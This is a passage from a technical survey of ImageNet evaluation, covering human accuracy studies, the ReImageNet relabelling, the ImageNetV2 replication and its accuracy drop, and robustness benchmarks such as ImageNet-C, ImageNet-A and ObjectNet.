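
The often-quoted human error of about 5% comes from one person, who labelled 1,500 images with five guesses per image. Shankar and colleagues ran a more careful test, for which five of them learned the 1,000 classes. They practised on 3,000 images, with immediate feedback on the hardest groups of animals, wrote a guide with detailed entries for 431 classes, and got help from a dog-show judge. Each then labelled the same 1,000 validation images, along with other images, taking a median of 26 seconds per image.

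The five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3% on multi-label accuracy, which counts any valid label as correct. The best network of the time scored 95.5%. On objects, as opposed to animals and other organisms, the people scored between 97.0% and 99.1% and the network scored 95.0%. Only ten images in the experiment were misclassified by all five people, nine of dogs and one of a monkey.

Two years later, Vasudevan and colleagues rescored the best of the five people with their updated labels and got 97.4%, against 97.8% for ViT-3B and 98.6% for Greedy Soups. On 1,000 images, the models' leads are 4 and 12 images. On objects, the person was still slightly ahead, at 99.0% to 98.8%. People with less preparation do much worse. The crowd workers in Tsipras's study chose from a handful of candidates, and the main object they picked matched the ImageNet label only about 80% of the time, though this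 comparison is stricter because it allows only one label.

### ReImageNet

The corrections of 2020 to 2022 mostly kept ImageNet's class definitions. Volkov and colleagues, at the Czech Technical University in Prague, started again from the images and called the result ReImageNet. They trained seven annotators, aged 16 to 50, who had no professional expertise in the classes but included dog enthusiasts, car enthusiasts and people who knew geology. The team sorted the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes, so annotators had to keep only a few similar classes in mind at a time.

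Before labelling, each annotator looked through a class and wrote down what the images showed, because class names often don't match the images. The class "ear, spike" should contain ears of grain, but most of its images show corn. "Tiger cat" contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. The team generally preferred renaming a class to discarding its images.

The annotators then drew a box around each object and labelled it. Their software suggested up to five boxes and showed the 20 highest-scoring classes from OpenCLIP, a network trained to match images with text. For difficult animals they consulted iNaturalist, a site with expert-verified photographs. They could also mark an object as uncertain or an image as containing none of the classes. In one case they traced a photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the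 label to "sidewinder", an American snake that looks almost the same. The team occasionally gave several annotators the same images without telling them and compared the results.

The labelling rules changed during annotation. At first the annotators had to label every object they could find, but some objects were only a few dozen pixels across and recognisable only from their surroundings, so the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. The team then limited the task to objects that stand out at first sight. Questions such as whether a toy gun is a gun led the team to add tags for toys and drawings, for reflections, and for objects identifiable only by reading text. A second pass through the images under the final rules was unfinished when the paper appeared, but Volkov and colleagues expected it to bring only minor changes.

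For the second pass, Volkov's team replaced OpenCLIP's suggestions with those of multimodal language models, which are chatbot models that also accept images. They did this because of results from an earlier study on 625 of the classes, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). In that study, annotators looked again at difficult images where OpenAI's GPT-4o had disagreed with them, without knowing where each of the competing labels came from. In about half of the cases they adopted GPT-4o's label or added it to their own, and in the rest they kept their original choice.

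ReImageNet gives 31,448 validation images one label and 16,666 (33.3%) several. The remaining 1,886 (3.8%) show no ImageNet class. Another 4,150 images show at least one class, but their original label is not among the valid ones, so 6,036 original labels, or about 12%, are wrong. The share of images with several labels is well above the 14.9% in ReaL and the 21.6% that Tsipras's team found. Volkov and colleagues attribute this to their initial rule of labelling everything, so the share depends partly on how small an object annotators are expected to notice.

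### Scores under the old and new labels

The table gives accuracies in per cent and excludes images without a valid class. Under the new labels, any valid answer counts as correct. The "disputed" column covers the 4,150 images whose old label the annotators rejected, and combines the paper's separate figures for images with one label and images with several.

| Model | Old labels | New labels | Disputed images, new labels | Tight crops | Expanded crops |
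| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54 | 77.64 | 44 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.95 | 77.04 | 45 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemma 4 | 69.48 | 74.87 | 45 | 59.68 | 65.78 |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.74 | 88.99 | 40 | 71.41 | 78.87 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.07 | 88.23 | 34 | 63.74 | 76.67 |
| EVA-02 | 91.33 | 91.38 | 34 | 57.95 | 77.81 |

GPT-5.4, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 are multimodal language models, and SigLIP2-g matches images with text. EfficientNetV2 and EVA-02 were trained on ImageNet's own labels. The new labels raise the language models' scores by five to six points and leave EVA-02's almost unchanged. On the disputed images, the models' ranking is nearly reversed.

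The language models are at a disadvantage in this comparison because they had to answer in free text without seeing the list of classes, and a separate program matched each answer to the nearest class name. In the earlier study, GPT-4o scored 77.6% without the list and 82.4% with it. The rise of five to six points is therefore more informative than the low totals.

Cropping lowered every score. Volkov and colleagues cut out all 96,051 boxes, which on average cover a third of the image, and EVA-02's accuracy fell by more than 33 points. They also expanded each box as far as possible without touching another one, which gave 38,628 crops with exactly one annotated object each. On these, EVA-02 lost 13.6 points and Gemma 4 lost 9.6. Part of the drop comes from a stricter task, because a model can name whichever object is easiest to recognise in a whole image with several objects, but not in a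 crop. Volkov and colleagues conclude that multimodal language models depend much less on context. However, Gemma 4 is the only one they tested on crops, and its advantage is much smaller on the expanded crops than on the tight ones.

### A perfect classifier and EVA-02

A classifier that gave a valid answer for every image would still disagree with the old label on the 4,150 disputed images. It could match the old label on at most 43,964 of the 48,114 images with a valid class, or about 91.4%. To reach that score, it would have to guess correctly which label had been the search term whenever an image had several valid ones. If it picked one at random, it would match the old label on roughly 39% of those images, assuming a typical number of labels per image, and score about 72% overall.

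EVA-02 scores 91.33% on the old labels, about 20 images short of the maximum for a model that gives only valid answers, but it scores 91.38% on the new labels, where a perfect model would score 100%. It gave a valid answer for about 42,570 of the 43,964 images whose old label is still valid. Its score on the old labels requires about 43,940 matches, so the other 1,370 or so must come from the disputed images. EVA-02 therefore gave the rejected label on at least a third of the disputed images.

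Volkov and colleagues add equivalent classes to the set of valid labels before scoring an answer, and they define the disputed images using this enlarged set. This implies that the 4,150 do not include images whose label merely changed to a synonym, such as from "notebook computer" to "laptop". If they did, the true maximum would be higher and some of the 1,370 matches would be harmless.

The study by Kisel and colleagues allows a check that does not depend on this point, because it accepts equivalent classes under both the old and the new labels. On its 31,250 images, EVA-02 was correct under the old labels 90.13% of the time and under both sets 84.37% of the time. It was therefore correct under only the old labels on about 1,800 images, or 61% of the 2,972 images whose label the annotators had rejected. For GPT-4o, the count was about 1,130 images, or 38%. These counts exclude images without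 a valid class, because the study treated every answer to them as correct under the new labels.

Some of these matches are probably ordinary mistakes. If a sidewinder in an image looks just like a horned viper, a classifier may repeat the wrong label without having learned anything about how ImageNet was made. But look-alikes should mislead GPT-4o too, and EVA-02 repeated the rejected labels much more often even though it was more accurate overall. The most likely explanation is that EVA-02 learned some of the habits that produced ImageNet's labels by training on them.

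### Hidden accuracy and real mistakes

Faulty labels may hide how good the models are. The gains of GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL, which have not learned from ImageNet's labels, are strong evidence for this, as are the mistakes that Vasudevan's panel overturned. Pushing top-1 accuracy on the old labels much beyond 91% would mostly reward guessing which search term was used to find each picture.

The other reading is that real errors remain, and the evidence for it is equally direct. EVA-02 misclassified 3.1%, or nearly 900, of the 28,685 images that have a single valid label and on which the old and new annotations agree. The 155 major mistakes of ViT-3B remained after a review that resolved every doubt in the network's favor. Vasudevan and colleagues also collected 68 images on which at least three of four strong networks had made major mistakes, and the best of the other networks they tried classified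 42 of them correctly. Label errors also inflate the old scores of networks like EVA-02, because predictions that repeat wrong labels count as correct. Correcting the labels added about as many right answers as it removed, so EVA-02's total barely changed.

The new labels have their own weakness, because models helped to produce them. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that the suggestions may bias annotators towards certain labels, even when the model's name is hidden, and that judging labels by whether models agree could build the biases of today's networks into the benchmark. This could favour SigLIP2-g, because it belongs to the same broad family as OpenCLIP, whose suggestions the annotators saw throughout the first pass. The commercial models may also change or disappear, which could make the procedure impossible to repeat exactly.

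Volkov and colleagues list other limits. All seven annotators had a European background, which may matter for classes such as "abaya". A mistake in a class definition affects the labels of every image in that class. The training labels remain uncorrected, and test sets derived from ImageNet inherit some of its errors. The annotators were not wildlife experts, so the team recommends using collections that specialists have checked, such as iNaturalist, for wildlife.

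## A second ImageNet test set collected the same way

Even with correct labels, ImageNet would have only one set of validation images, which researchers have used to compare networks since 2012. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new images, called ImageNetV2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every network they tried did worse on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. They also made a smaller new test set for CIFAR-10.

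### Copying the procedure

The team modelled the new test set on the validation set because most published accuracies are measured on it and because nearly all of its images came from one source, the photo-sharing site Flickr. They searched Flickr for each class name and its synonyms, at first only among photographs from 11 July 2012 to 11 July 2013, the year after the final release of the 2012 data. They avoided the original dates, though these would have been a closer match, because the good photographs from those years might already have been taken for ImageNet. For classes with too few results, they extended the window by a year. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" ranking might rely on a network trained on ImageNet. The searches produced 208,145 candidate images.

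Crowd workers then saw grids of 48 images and marked the ones that contained a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who marked it is the image's selection frequency. Each grid also contained at least six original validation images, three of them from that class, so the team could estimate how often the same workers selected the originals. For each class, the team divided the original images into five bands of selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions. If 40% of the original goldfish images fell between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that band. The new images had an average selection frequency of 0.73, against 0.71 for the originals.

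Finally, the researchers looked through the whole set themselves and replaced wrong images and near-duplicates over 33 rounds. In one round, about half of the "great white shark" images showed models of sharks. The researchers ran no networks on the images until the set was finished.

CIFAR-10 was easier to replicate because Krizhevsky's team had left many suitable thumbnails unused. Recht and colleagues matched the most common search terms in each class (for airplanes, the top one is "stealth bomber"). One of them selected images using the instructions originally given to the students, another checked the selection, and they kept about 2,000.

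### Three parts of the drop

Let S be the old test set and D its distribution, and let S′ and D′ be the new ones. The increase in a network's error from S to S′ is the sum of three differences:

error on S′ − error on S = [R(h, D) − error on S] + [R(h, D′) − R(h, D)] + [error on S′ − R(h, D′)]

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, which is large if researchers have fitted their networks to the particular images in S. The second is the distribution gap, which is the change in population risk from D to D′. The third, which Recht and colleagues call the generalisation gap, is only the sampling error of the new test set and does not involve training error.

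Sampling error cannot explain the drop. Nobody had used the new images to choose a network, so the usual bounds on sampling error apply. With 10,000 images, the measured accuracy is within 1 percentage point of its expected value with 95% confidence, and within 2 percentage points with 99.99% confidence.

Of the two remaining gaps, many researchers would have suspected the adaptivity gap before the experiment, because ImageNet's validation labels are public. Researchers routinely adjust their networks and keep the changes that raise the validation score.

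### Lower scores in almost the same order

These are some of the top-1 accuracies, in per cent:

| Dataset | Classifier | Old test set | New test set | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | PNASNet, the best on the old images | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |
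| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet, the best on both sets | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, the weakest | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 |

The best ImageNet network also lost 6 points of top-5 accuracy, which Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress. But the ranking barely changed. PNASNet moved from first place to third, and AlexNet was 64th on both sets. A straight line describes the top-1 results on ImageNet well:

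new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

For a network with 76% accuracy on the old images, the line gives a new accuracy of 84.4 − 20.2, or about 64%. For a network at 80%, it gives 68.6%, so four more points on the old images correspond to about 4.4 more on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 the line is steeper, with a slope of 1.69 and an offset of −72.7.

### Did researchers overfit the old test set?

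From AlexNet in 2012 to PNASNet in 2018, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old ImageNet images and 28.2 on the new. If the progress had come from fitting the validation images, later networks should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. The slope of new accuracy against old accuracy is even higher for CIFAR-10, where this kind of fitting should have been worse because the networks take less compute to train and researchers have had many more chances to tune them.

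Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this does not exclude every kind of overfitting. If tuning had inflated all the old scores by the same amount, the line would have the same slope. In another experiment, they moved the validation images into the training set, held out 50,000 training images in their place and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch. They did this five times with different held-out images. If the ResNet-50's design had been tuned to the validation images, its accuracy should have been lower on the held-out ones. Its top-5 accuracy on the held-out images was between 92.55% and 92.62%, against 92.5% on the validation images and 84.7% on the new test set. The check is imperfect because researchers also tune networks to do well on the training images.

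Luck in picking the best network can't account for the drop either. If 1,000 networks all had a true accuracy of 76% and made independent mistakes, their scores on 50,000 images would vary with a standard deviation of 0.19 points, and the highest score would be only about 0.6 points too high. Adapting each network to earlier test results can inflate scores more than this, but it would take a lot of adaptation to inflate them by 11 points.

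*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) attributes the fact that reuse does so little harm partly to the similarity of the networks. If they mostly get the same images wrong, their scores rise and fall together, so the highest score owes less to luck. The paper also recounts Blum and Hardt's argument that researchers who pay attention only to networks that beat the previous best learn little about the test images.

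Studies of other datasets found similar results. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes a test of networks on MNIST's "lost digits", which almost nobody had used before. Networks that did better on the old digits also did better on the new ones. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites a study of Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, where rankings on the public test data predicted rankings on hidden data very well, even with thousands of teams competing. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) also attributes the drops on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 mostly to distribution shift.

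### Slightly harder images

Recht and colleagues therefore blame the distribution gap, and suggest that the new images are slightly harder. To test how much the selection of images matters, they drew two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates. All three sets consist of images that the team had reviewed by hand:

| How the team chose ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
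| --- | --- | --- |
| In the same proportions as the originals | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random among those with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Those with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Accuracy varies by about 14 points across the three sets, as much as it does among nearly all the convolutional networks after AlexNet. So the rule for picking images can affect a score as much as the choice among those networks.

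A simple model shows how harder images could lower every score without changing the ranking. Give each network a skill s and each image a difficulty t, and suppose that the network is right with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the network's accuracy is

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

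Applying the inverse of Φ to the accuracy gives a linear function of skill, so plotting the networks' transformed accuracies on one test set against those on another gives a straight line. If only μ differs between the test sets, every network's transformed accuracy drops by the same amount. A drop of 0.34 reproduces all four ImageNet rows of the results to within about one percentage point. It lowers an accuracy of 82.9% to 72.9% and one of 56.5% to 43.0%.

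In this model, the weaker of those two networks loses more accuracy because Φ is steepest near 50%. A uniform increase in difficulty would therefore produce a slope above 1 at these accuracies, even if later networks weren't robust in some new way. Recht and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration, and it doesn't identify what makes an image difficult.

Whatever causes the drop in accuracy affects people much less. For CIFAR-10, nine graduate students labelled the hardest 5% of images in each test set, and on average they did 0.8 points better on the new images. The five trained people in the study by Shankar and colleagues were as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on the original validation images, while every network did worse. On images of objects, they beat the best network by 4 points in the original set and by 10 points in ImageNetV2.

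### Noise in the selection frequency

The new images were harder even though they were supposed to match the old ones in selection frequency. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching had failed.

The share of ten workers who select an image is a noisy estimate of how often workers in general would select it. Suppose eight out of ten select a Flickr candidate. Because most candidates are poor, the true rate for this one is more likely to be below 80% than above it. For an ImageNet image with the same score, the true rate is more likely to be above 80%, because ImageNet's images had already passed a similar vote. Pairing images with the same score therefore tends to match a better old image with a worse new one, even though the noise is as likely to raise a score as to lower it.

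Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of coins that always land heads. If you toss every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that landed heads each time, you can't tell them from the rigged ones without tossing them again.

They also worked out a simple case in which the true selection frequencies follow Beta(α, β) on Flickr and Beta(α + 1, β), which leans higher, in ImageNet. With n workers per image, the matched set is a mixture in which a share n/(n + α + β) follows ImageNet's distribution and the rest follows Flickr's. For α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the new set is effectively unfiltered, and adding workers reduces this share but never brings it to zero.

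To correct for this bias, Engstrom's team had 40 new workers judge each image, under stricter entry requirements and for better pay. The workers selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7% of the time, so the new images were selected about 5 points less often, rather than 2 points more often as the earlier results had suggested. The original data also contain signs of the bias. When the team repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the networks' average drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

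They then estimated how accurate the networks would be if the new images had the same selection frequencies as the old. Reweighting the images by the new measurements cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Some bias remained because measurements from forty workers are still noisy. The jackknife, a standard statistical correction, lowered the estimated drop to 4.6 points, and a model of the true selection frequencies lowered it to 3.6 ± 1.5. The slope of the line also fell, from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so there was no longer clear evidence that later networks gain more on the new images than on the old, and there was still no sign of diminishing returns.

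This result supports the idea that the new images are harder and explains how they became so. It also means that most of the 11.7-point drop would not occur on equally clear photographs from a later year. For the remaining 3.6 points, Engstrom and colleagues list several possible causes, including a real distribution shift, overfitting to the old test set and differences between workers in how readily they select images. Another is that the old images passed two rounds of judgement, years apart and perhaps by different standards, while the new ones passed only the later round.

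### Images with several labels

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues attribute much of the drop to images that show several classes (*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, 2024, revised 2025). They tested 315 networks trained on ImageNet: the 100 most accurate in a public collection and 215 others chosen to cover the rest of the range. Top-1 accuracy dropped by about 6 to 14 points. When any valid label counted as correct, the drop was 0 to 11 points, and 78 networks lost less than one point.

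Their third measure tests whether a network recognises everything in the image. If an image has k valid labels, they compare these with the network's k highest-scoring classes. They average the results separately for images with one label, two labels and so on, then average these groups with equal weight. On this measure the networks lost between 0 and 6 points. Equal weighting removes the effect of one dataset having more multi-label images, but it also changes the scale, so 6 points here are not comparable to 6 points of top-1 accuracy.

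The argument depends on how common such images are. Anzaku and colleagues give about 16% for the old validation set and 48% for the new one, but the first figure comes from the ReaL labels and the second from the team's own annotations. Volkov and colleagues found twice the ReaL share in the same old images. Shankar's team annotated samples of both sets in a single study and found 30.0% for the old set and 34.4% for the new one, a difference of 4.4 points, compared with 32 in Anzaku's figures.

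Tsipras's team found top-1 accuracy to be roughly 10 points lower on images with several objects. Raising the share of such images by 4.4 percentage points would therefore lower accuracy by about 0.4 points, and even raising it by 32 would lower accuracy by only about 3. The gap would also shrink, whether or not the images differed, if the new set's annotators were more generous with labels, because networks would then score higher on it under any rule that accepts every valid label.

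Anzaku and colleagues acknowledge that annotation protocols may explain some of the difference in shares. They also found that, by their third measure, the networks usually did slightly worse on the new set even among images with the same number of labels. Their conclusion that networks do equally well or better on ImageNetV2 on average is stronger than these results support. Multi-label images probably account for part of the drop, though much less than comparing 16% with 48% suggests.

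Wrong labels are a less likely cause. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that an earlier relabelling by Anzaku's team found 11.9% of ImageNetV2's labels to be wrong, about the same as Volkov's figure for the old set. Two further judges put the share at 13.1% on a sample of 400 images, but they flagged only 57% of the images that the relabelling had rejected.

Among newer networks, the smallest drop in top-1 accuracy is about 6 points, compared with just over 10 for the best networks that Recht and colleagues tested. Higher accuracy alone would explain most of this improvement, since the same loss of 0.34 on the transformed scale takes a network from 90% to about 83%. Researchers use the term "effective robustness" for accuracy beyond such a prediction.

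The corrections for selection frequency and for multiple labels can't simply be added, because workers may also select cluttered images less often. Recht and colleagues suggest hiding part of the original collection of future datasets for several years to allow a cleaner test. D′ would then equal D, so any drop beyond sampling error would have to come from adaptation to the old test set. They knew of no such hidden data for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

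## Test sets of sketches, corruptions and unusual views

Recht's team tried to keep the distribution of images unchanged but didn't quite succeed. Other researchers have changed it on purpose by blurring photographs, replacing them with drawings or photographing objects from odd angles. These test sets keep ImageNet's class names, so any ImageNet network can be tested on them without retraining.

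### Five shifted test sets

Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, and Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, describe the most widely used sets:

| Test set | Images | ImageNet classes | Contents | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-C | 3.75 million | 1,000 | Validation images altered by a program | Image quality |
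| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Web photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | Difficulty for that network |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Art, cartoons, toys, video games | Style |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 1,000 | Sketches | Style, with little colour or texture |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 113 | New photographs from unusual views | Viewpoint and setting |

Of the five test sets, ImageNet-C best isolates the change it tests. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images at five levels of severity. The underlying photograph and its label stay the same, so only the corruption can explain a change in the classifier's answer. The other four sets change several things at once. For example, a sketch of a frog differs from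 a photograph of one in colour, texture and background, and usually shows a different frog.

Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no change in relative corruption robustness between AlexNet and the ResNets. The ResNets were more accurate on corrupted images mainly because they were more accurate overall.

*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a later criticism that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications because it treats a corruption as unfamiliar even after the network has processed many examples of it. For example, a dirty camera lens produces the same blur all day, so an engineer could adapt the network to it.

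### Photographs chosen because a network failed

ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, drawn from a large number of labelled photographs on Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites. That network therefore scores 0% on the set, and the selection also distorts comparisons among other networks.

Suppose that networks A and B each classify 750 of 1,000 photographs correctly. They share 200 mistakes, and each makes 50 more of its own. On a test set made of A's 250 mistakes, A scores 0% and B scores 20%. On a set made of B's mistakes, the scores are reversed. The two networks are equally accurate on the original photographs, and the difference comes entirely from which network was used to select the test images. A third network's score would depend partly on how many mistakes it shares with that network.

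Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found the effect in real scores. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet did little better than chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate networks, ImageNet-A scores rose steeply with ImageNet accuracy. They had to fit two separate lines that met at ResNet-50. Fast progress on ImageNet-A is therefore partly a result of how its creators chose the images.

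### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues give the example of two networks, one of which scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, while the other scores 90% and 76%. The second does better on the shifted images but loses 14 points, against 5 for the first. To decide which is more robust, they compare each network with what others of the same standard accuracy usually achieve:

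ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of network f on the standard set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted set, and β gives the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary network with that standard accuracy. The difference ρ is the network's effective robustness. To find β, the team plotted networks trained on ImageNet without any special measures and fitted a straight line on logit-scaled axes:

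ln[β(x) / (1 − β(x))] = m · ln[x / (1 − x)] + c

The logit, ln[x / (1 − x)], stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so the fitted accuracies never leave that range.

Suppose m = 1 and c = −1, so that the line divides the odds of a correct answer by e, or about 2.72. The first network's standard accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The line predicts odds of 1.47 to 1, or 59.5% accuracy, so the network's effective robustness is 75 − 59.5 = 15.5 points. For the second network, the odds fall from 9 to 3.31, so the line predicts 76.8% and the effective robustness is −0.8 points. The first network is therefore far more robust than its standard accuracy predicts, while the second is about as robust as predicted.

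A positive ρ doesn't make a training method useful. Suppose a new method took the second network from 90% standard and 76% shifted accuracy to 80% and 65%. The network's effective robustness would rise to 5.5 points, but it would get more images wrong on both sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, τ, the change in shifted accuracy that a method causes, which is −11 points in this example.

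### What helped in 2020

Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks in 213 settings. Of these networks, 86 used a technique meant to increase robustness, such as special augmentation, 30 were trained on much more data, and the rest were ordinary. Most of the settings used synthetic changes to the images, including 38 kinds of corruption. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and frames from videos.

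Accuracy on the standard test set predicted accuracy on ObjectNet with an r² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Techniques designed to improve robustness mostly left networks' accuracy close to what this fit predicted, and success on synthetic corruptions at most weakly predicted success on unmodified photographs. A good ImageNet-C score is evidence that a network can handle noise and blur, but little evidence that it can handle unusual camera angles.

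Training on more varied data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had −0.23, so a large dataset did not guarantee a gain.

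Networks trained to resist adversarial examples had positive effective robustness on one kind of natural shift, averaging 6.7 and 4.9 points on two video sets. The test required a network to correctly classify both a video frame and the hardest of the surrounding frames. But the relative robustness of the adversarially trained ResNet-50s was negative, at −8.5 and −0.7 points, so the same architecture with ordinary training would have classified more of the frames correctly.

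### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) asked how widely such lines occur. They trained more than 3,000 classifiers, from neural networks to older methods such as nearest neighbours, and compared each one's accuracy on the training distribution D with its accuracy on a shifted distribution D′. They converted the accuracies to the probit scale, which is close to the logit scale, by applying the inverse of Φ, the function from the simple model of image difficulty.

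| Trained on | Shifted test set | Classifiers | R² of the line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another replication | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, shrunken ImageNet images | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
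| Wildlife photographs, after ImageNet | Cameras at new locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs alone | Cameras at new locations | 63 | 0.536 |

In most of these cases, two networks with the same accuracy on D had nearly the same accuracy on D′, although the general bound from total variation distance allows them to differ widely. Changing the size of a network, stopping its training early or giving it fewer images from D moved it along the line. So for these shifts, reducing the ordinary test error also reduced errors on the shifted images at a predictable rate. The fit in the last row is much weaker and leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained.

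### Where the line weakens or turns downwards

The clearest exception is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. The classifier must decide whether a small patch contains tumour. The shifted test set comes from a hospital that contributed no training images and has different staining and imaging practices. Among networks with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95%. Neither averaging each network over ten training runs nor pre-training on ImageNet removed the spread, but strong augmentation reduced it.

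The line also failed for some corruptions of CIFAR-10, especially Gaussian noise. Miller and colleagues offer a candidate explanation based on the covariance of the data, which describes how much the images vary in each direction. Suppose that two classes have means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. A linear classifier with weights w then has

accuracy = Φ(w·μ / √(wᵀΣw))

If a shift multiplies Σ by γ², it divides the number inside Φ by γ for every classifier, so the probit accuracies fall on a straight line. Gaussian noise instead adds the same variance in every direction, which harms classifiers that rely on directions where the images varied little before the noise.

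For example, suppose one classifier uses a measurement with class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another uses one with class means of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Both are right 84% of the time on D, so their accuracy there can't be used to predict which will handle noise better. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both measurements lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 81% and the second's to 58%.

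The line can even slope downwards if networks gain accuracy on D by relying more on a feature that stops working under D′. Suppose that, in a problem with two classes, a classifier that looks only at the object is right 80% of the time under either distribution, while the background matches the label 95% of the time under D and 50% under D′. A classifier that goes by the background on a random share s of the images, and by the object on the rest, has an accuracy of 80 + 15s per cent on D and 80 − 30s per cent on D′. Accuracy on D′ falls by two points for each point gained on D, so the classifier with the lowest test error on D would be the worst one for D′.

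Ho and colleagues found a different kind of exception, in which ordinary accuracy poorly predicted how networks ranked on shifted test sets. They took 3,000 vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and compare the patches with each other, from three large trained networks that contain many smaller ones. They tested these 3,000 on eight shifted sets, including ImageNet-C, -A, -R and -Sketch. In one group of 1,000 networks, ImageNet accuracy varied by 1.06 points, while accuracy on a set of computer-generated pictures varied by 9.79.

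This is consistent with the earlier lines. A scatter of a few points around the line hardly matters when networks range from 40% to 90% on ImageNet, but it can hide the line among networks that differ by one point. Standard accuracy therefore isn't enough to choose between two similar networks. Of the design features that Ho and colleagues varied, the embedding dimension, which is the length of the list of numbers that describes each patch, generally correlated most with shifted accuracy. Networks with longer lists generally did better.

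### Estimating accuracy without labels

An engineer who deploys a classifier in a new place usually has plenty of images from there but no labels. Yu and colleagues compared ten methods for estimating accuracy in this situation, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets, 27 of which were image datasets.

One method, average thresholded confidence, predicts accuracy from the probability that a network gives its answer. If the network is right on 80% of the labelled validation images, the method finds the confidence level that 80% of those images exceed. The predicted accuracy is the share of new images above that level. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often an answer stays the same when the image changes slightly. The agreement method measures how often different networks give the same answer.

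The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy, which is 1 if a method puts the models in exactly the right order and −1 if it reverses the order. For ImageNet-C, Yu and colleagues used only the highest severity.

| Shifted set | Confidence threshold | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 0.845 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.933 | 0.790 | 0.933 |
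| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.961 | 0.846 | 0.838 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.742 | 0.859 | 0.926 |
| ObjectNet | 0.794 | 0.875 | 0.973 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.503 | 0.818 | 0.197 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.296 | −0.513 | −0.637 |

Ranking the networks by their ordinary accuracy would work about as well on ImageNetV2, so the high values there are weak evidence for these methods. A useful method has to work where ordinary accuracy ranks the networks poorly, and on Camelyon17 two of the three ranked them closer to the reverse of the correct order. Results were also poor for groups of images that break a pattern in the training data. For example, in a dataset of faces where most blond people are women, networks classify blond men as not blond with high confidence, so any method that relies on confidence will overestimate the accuracy.

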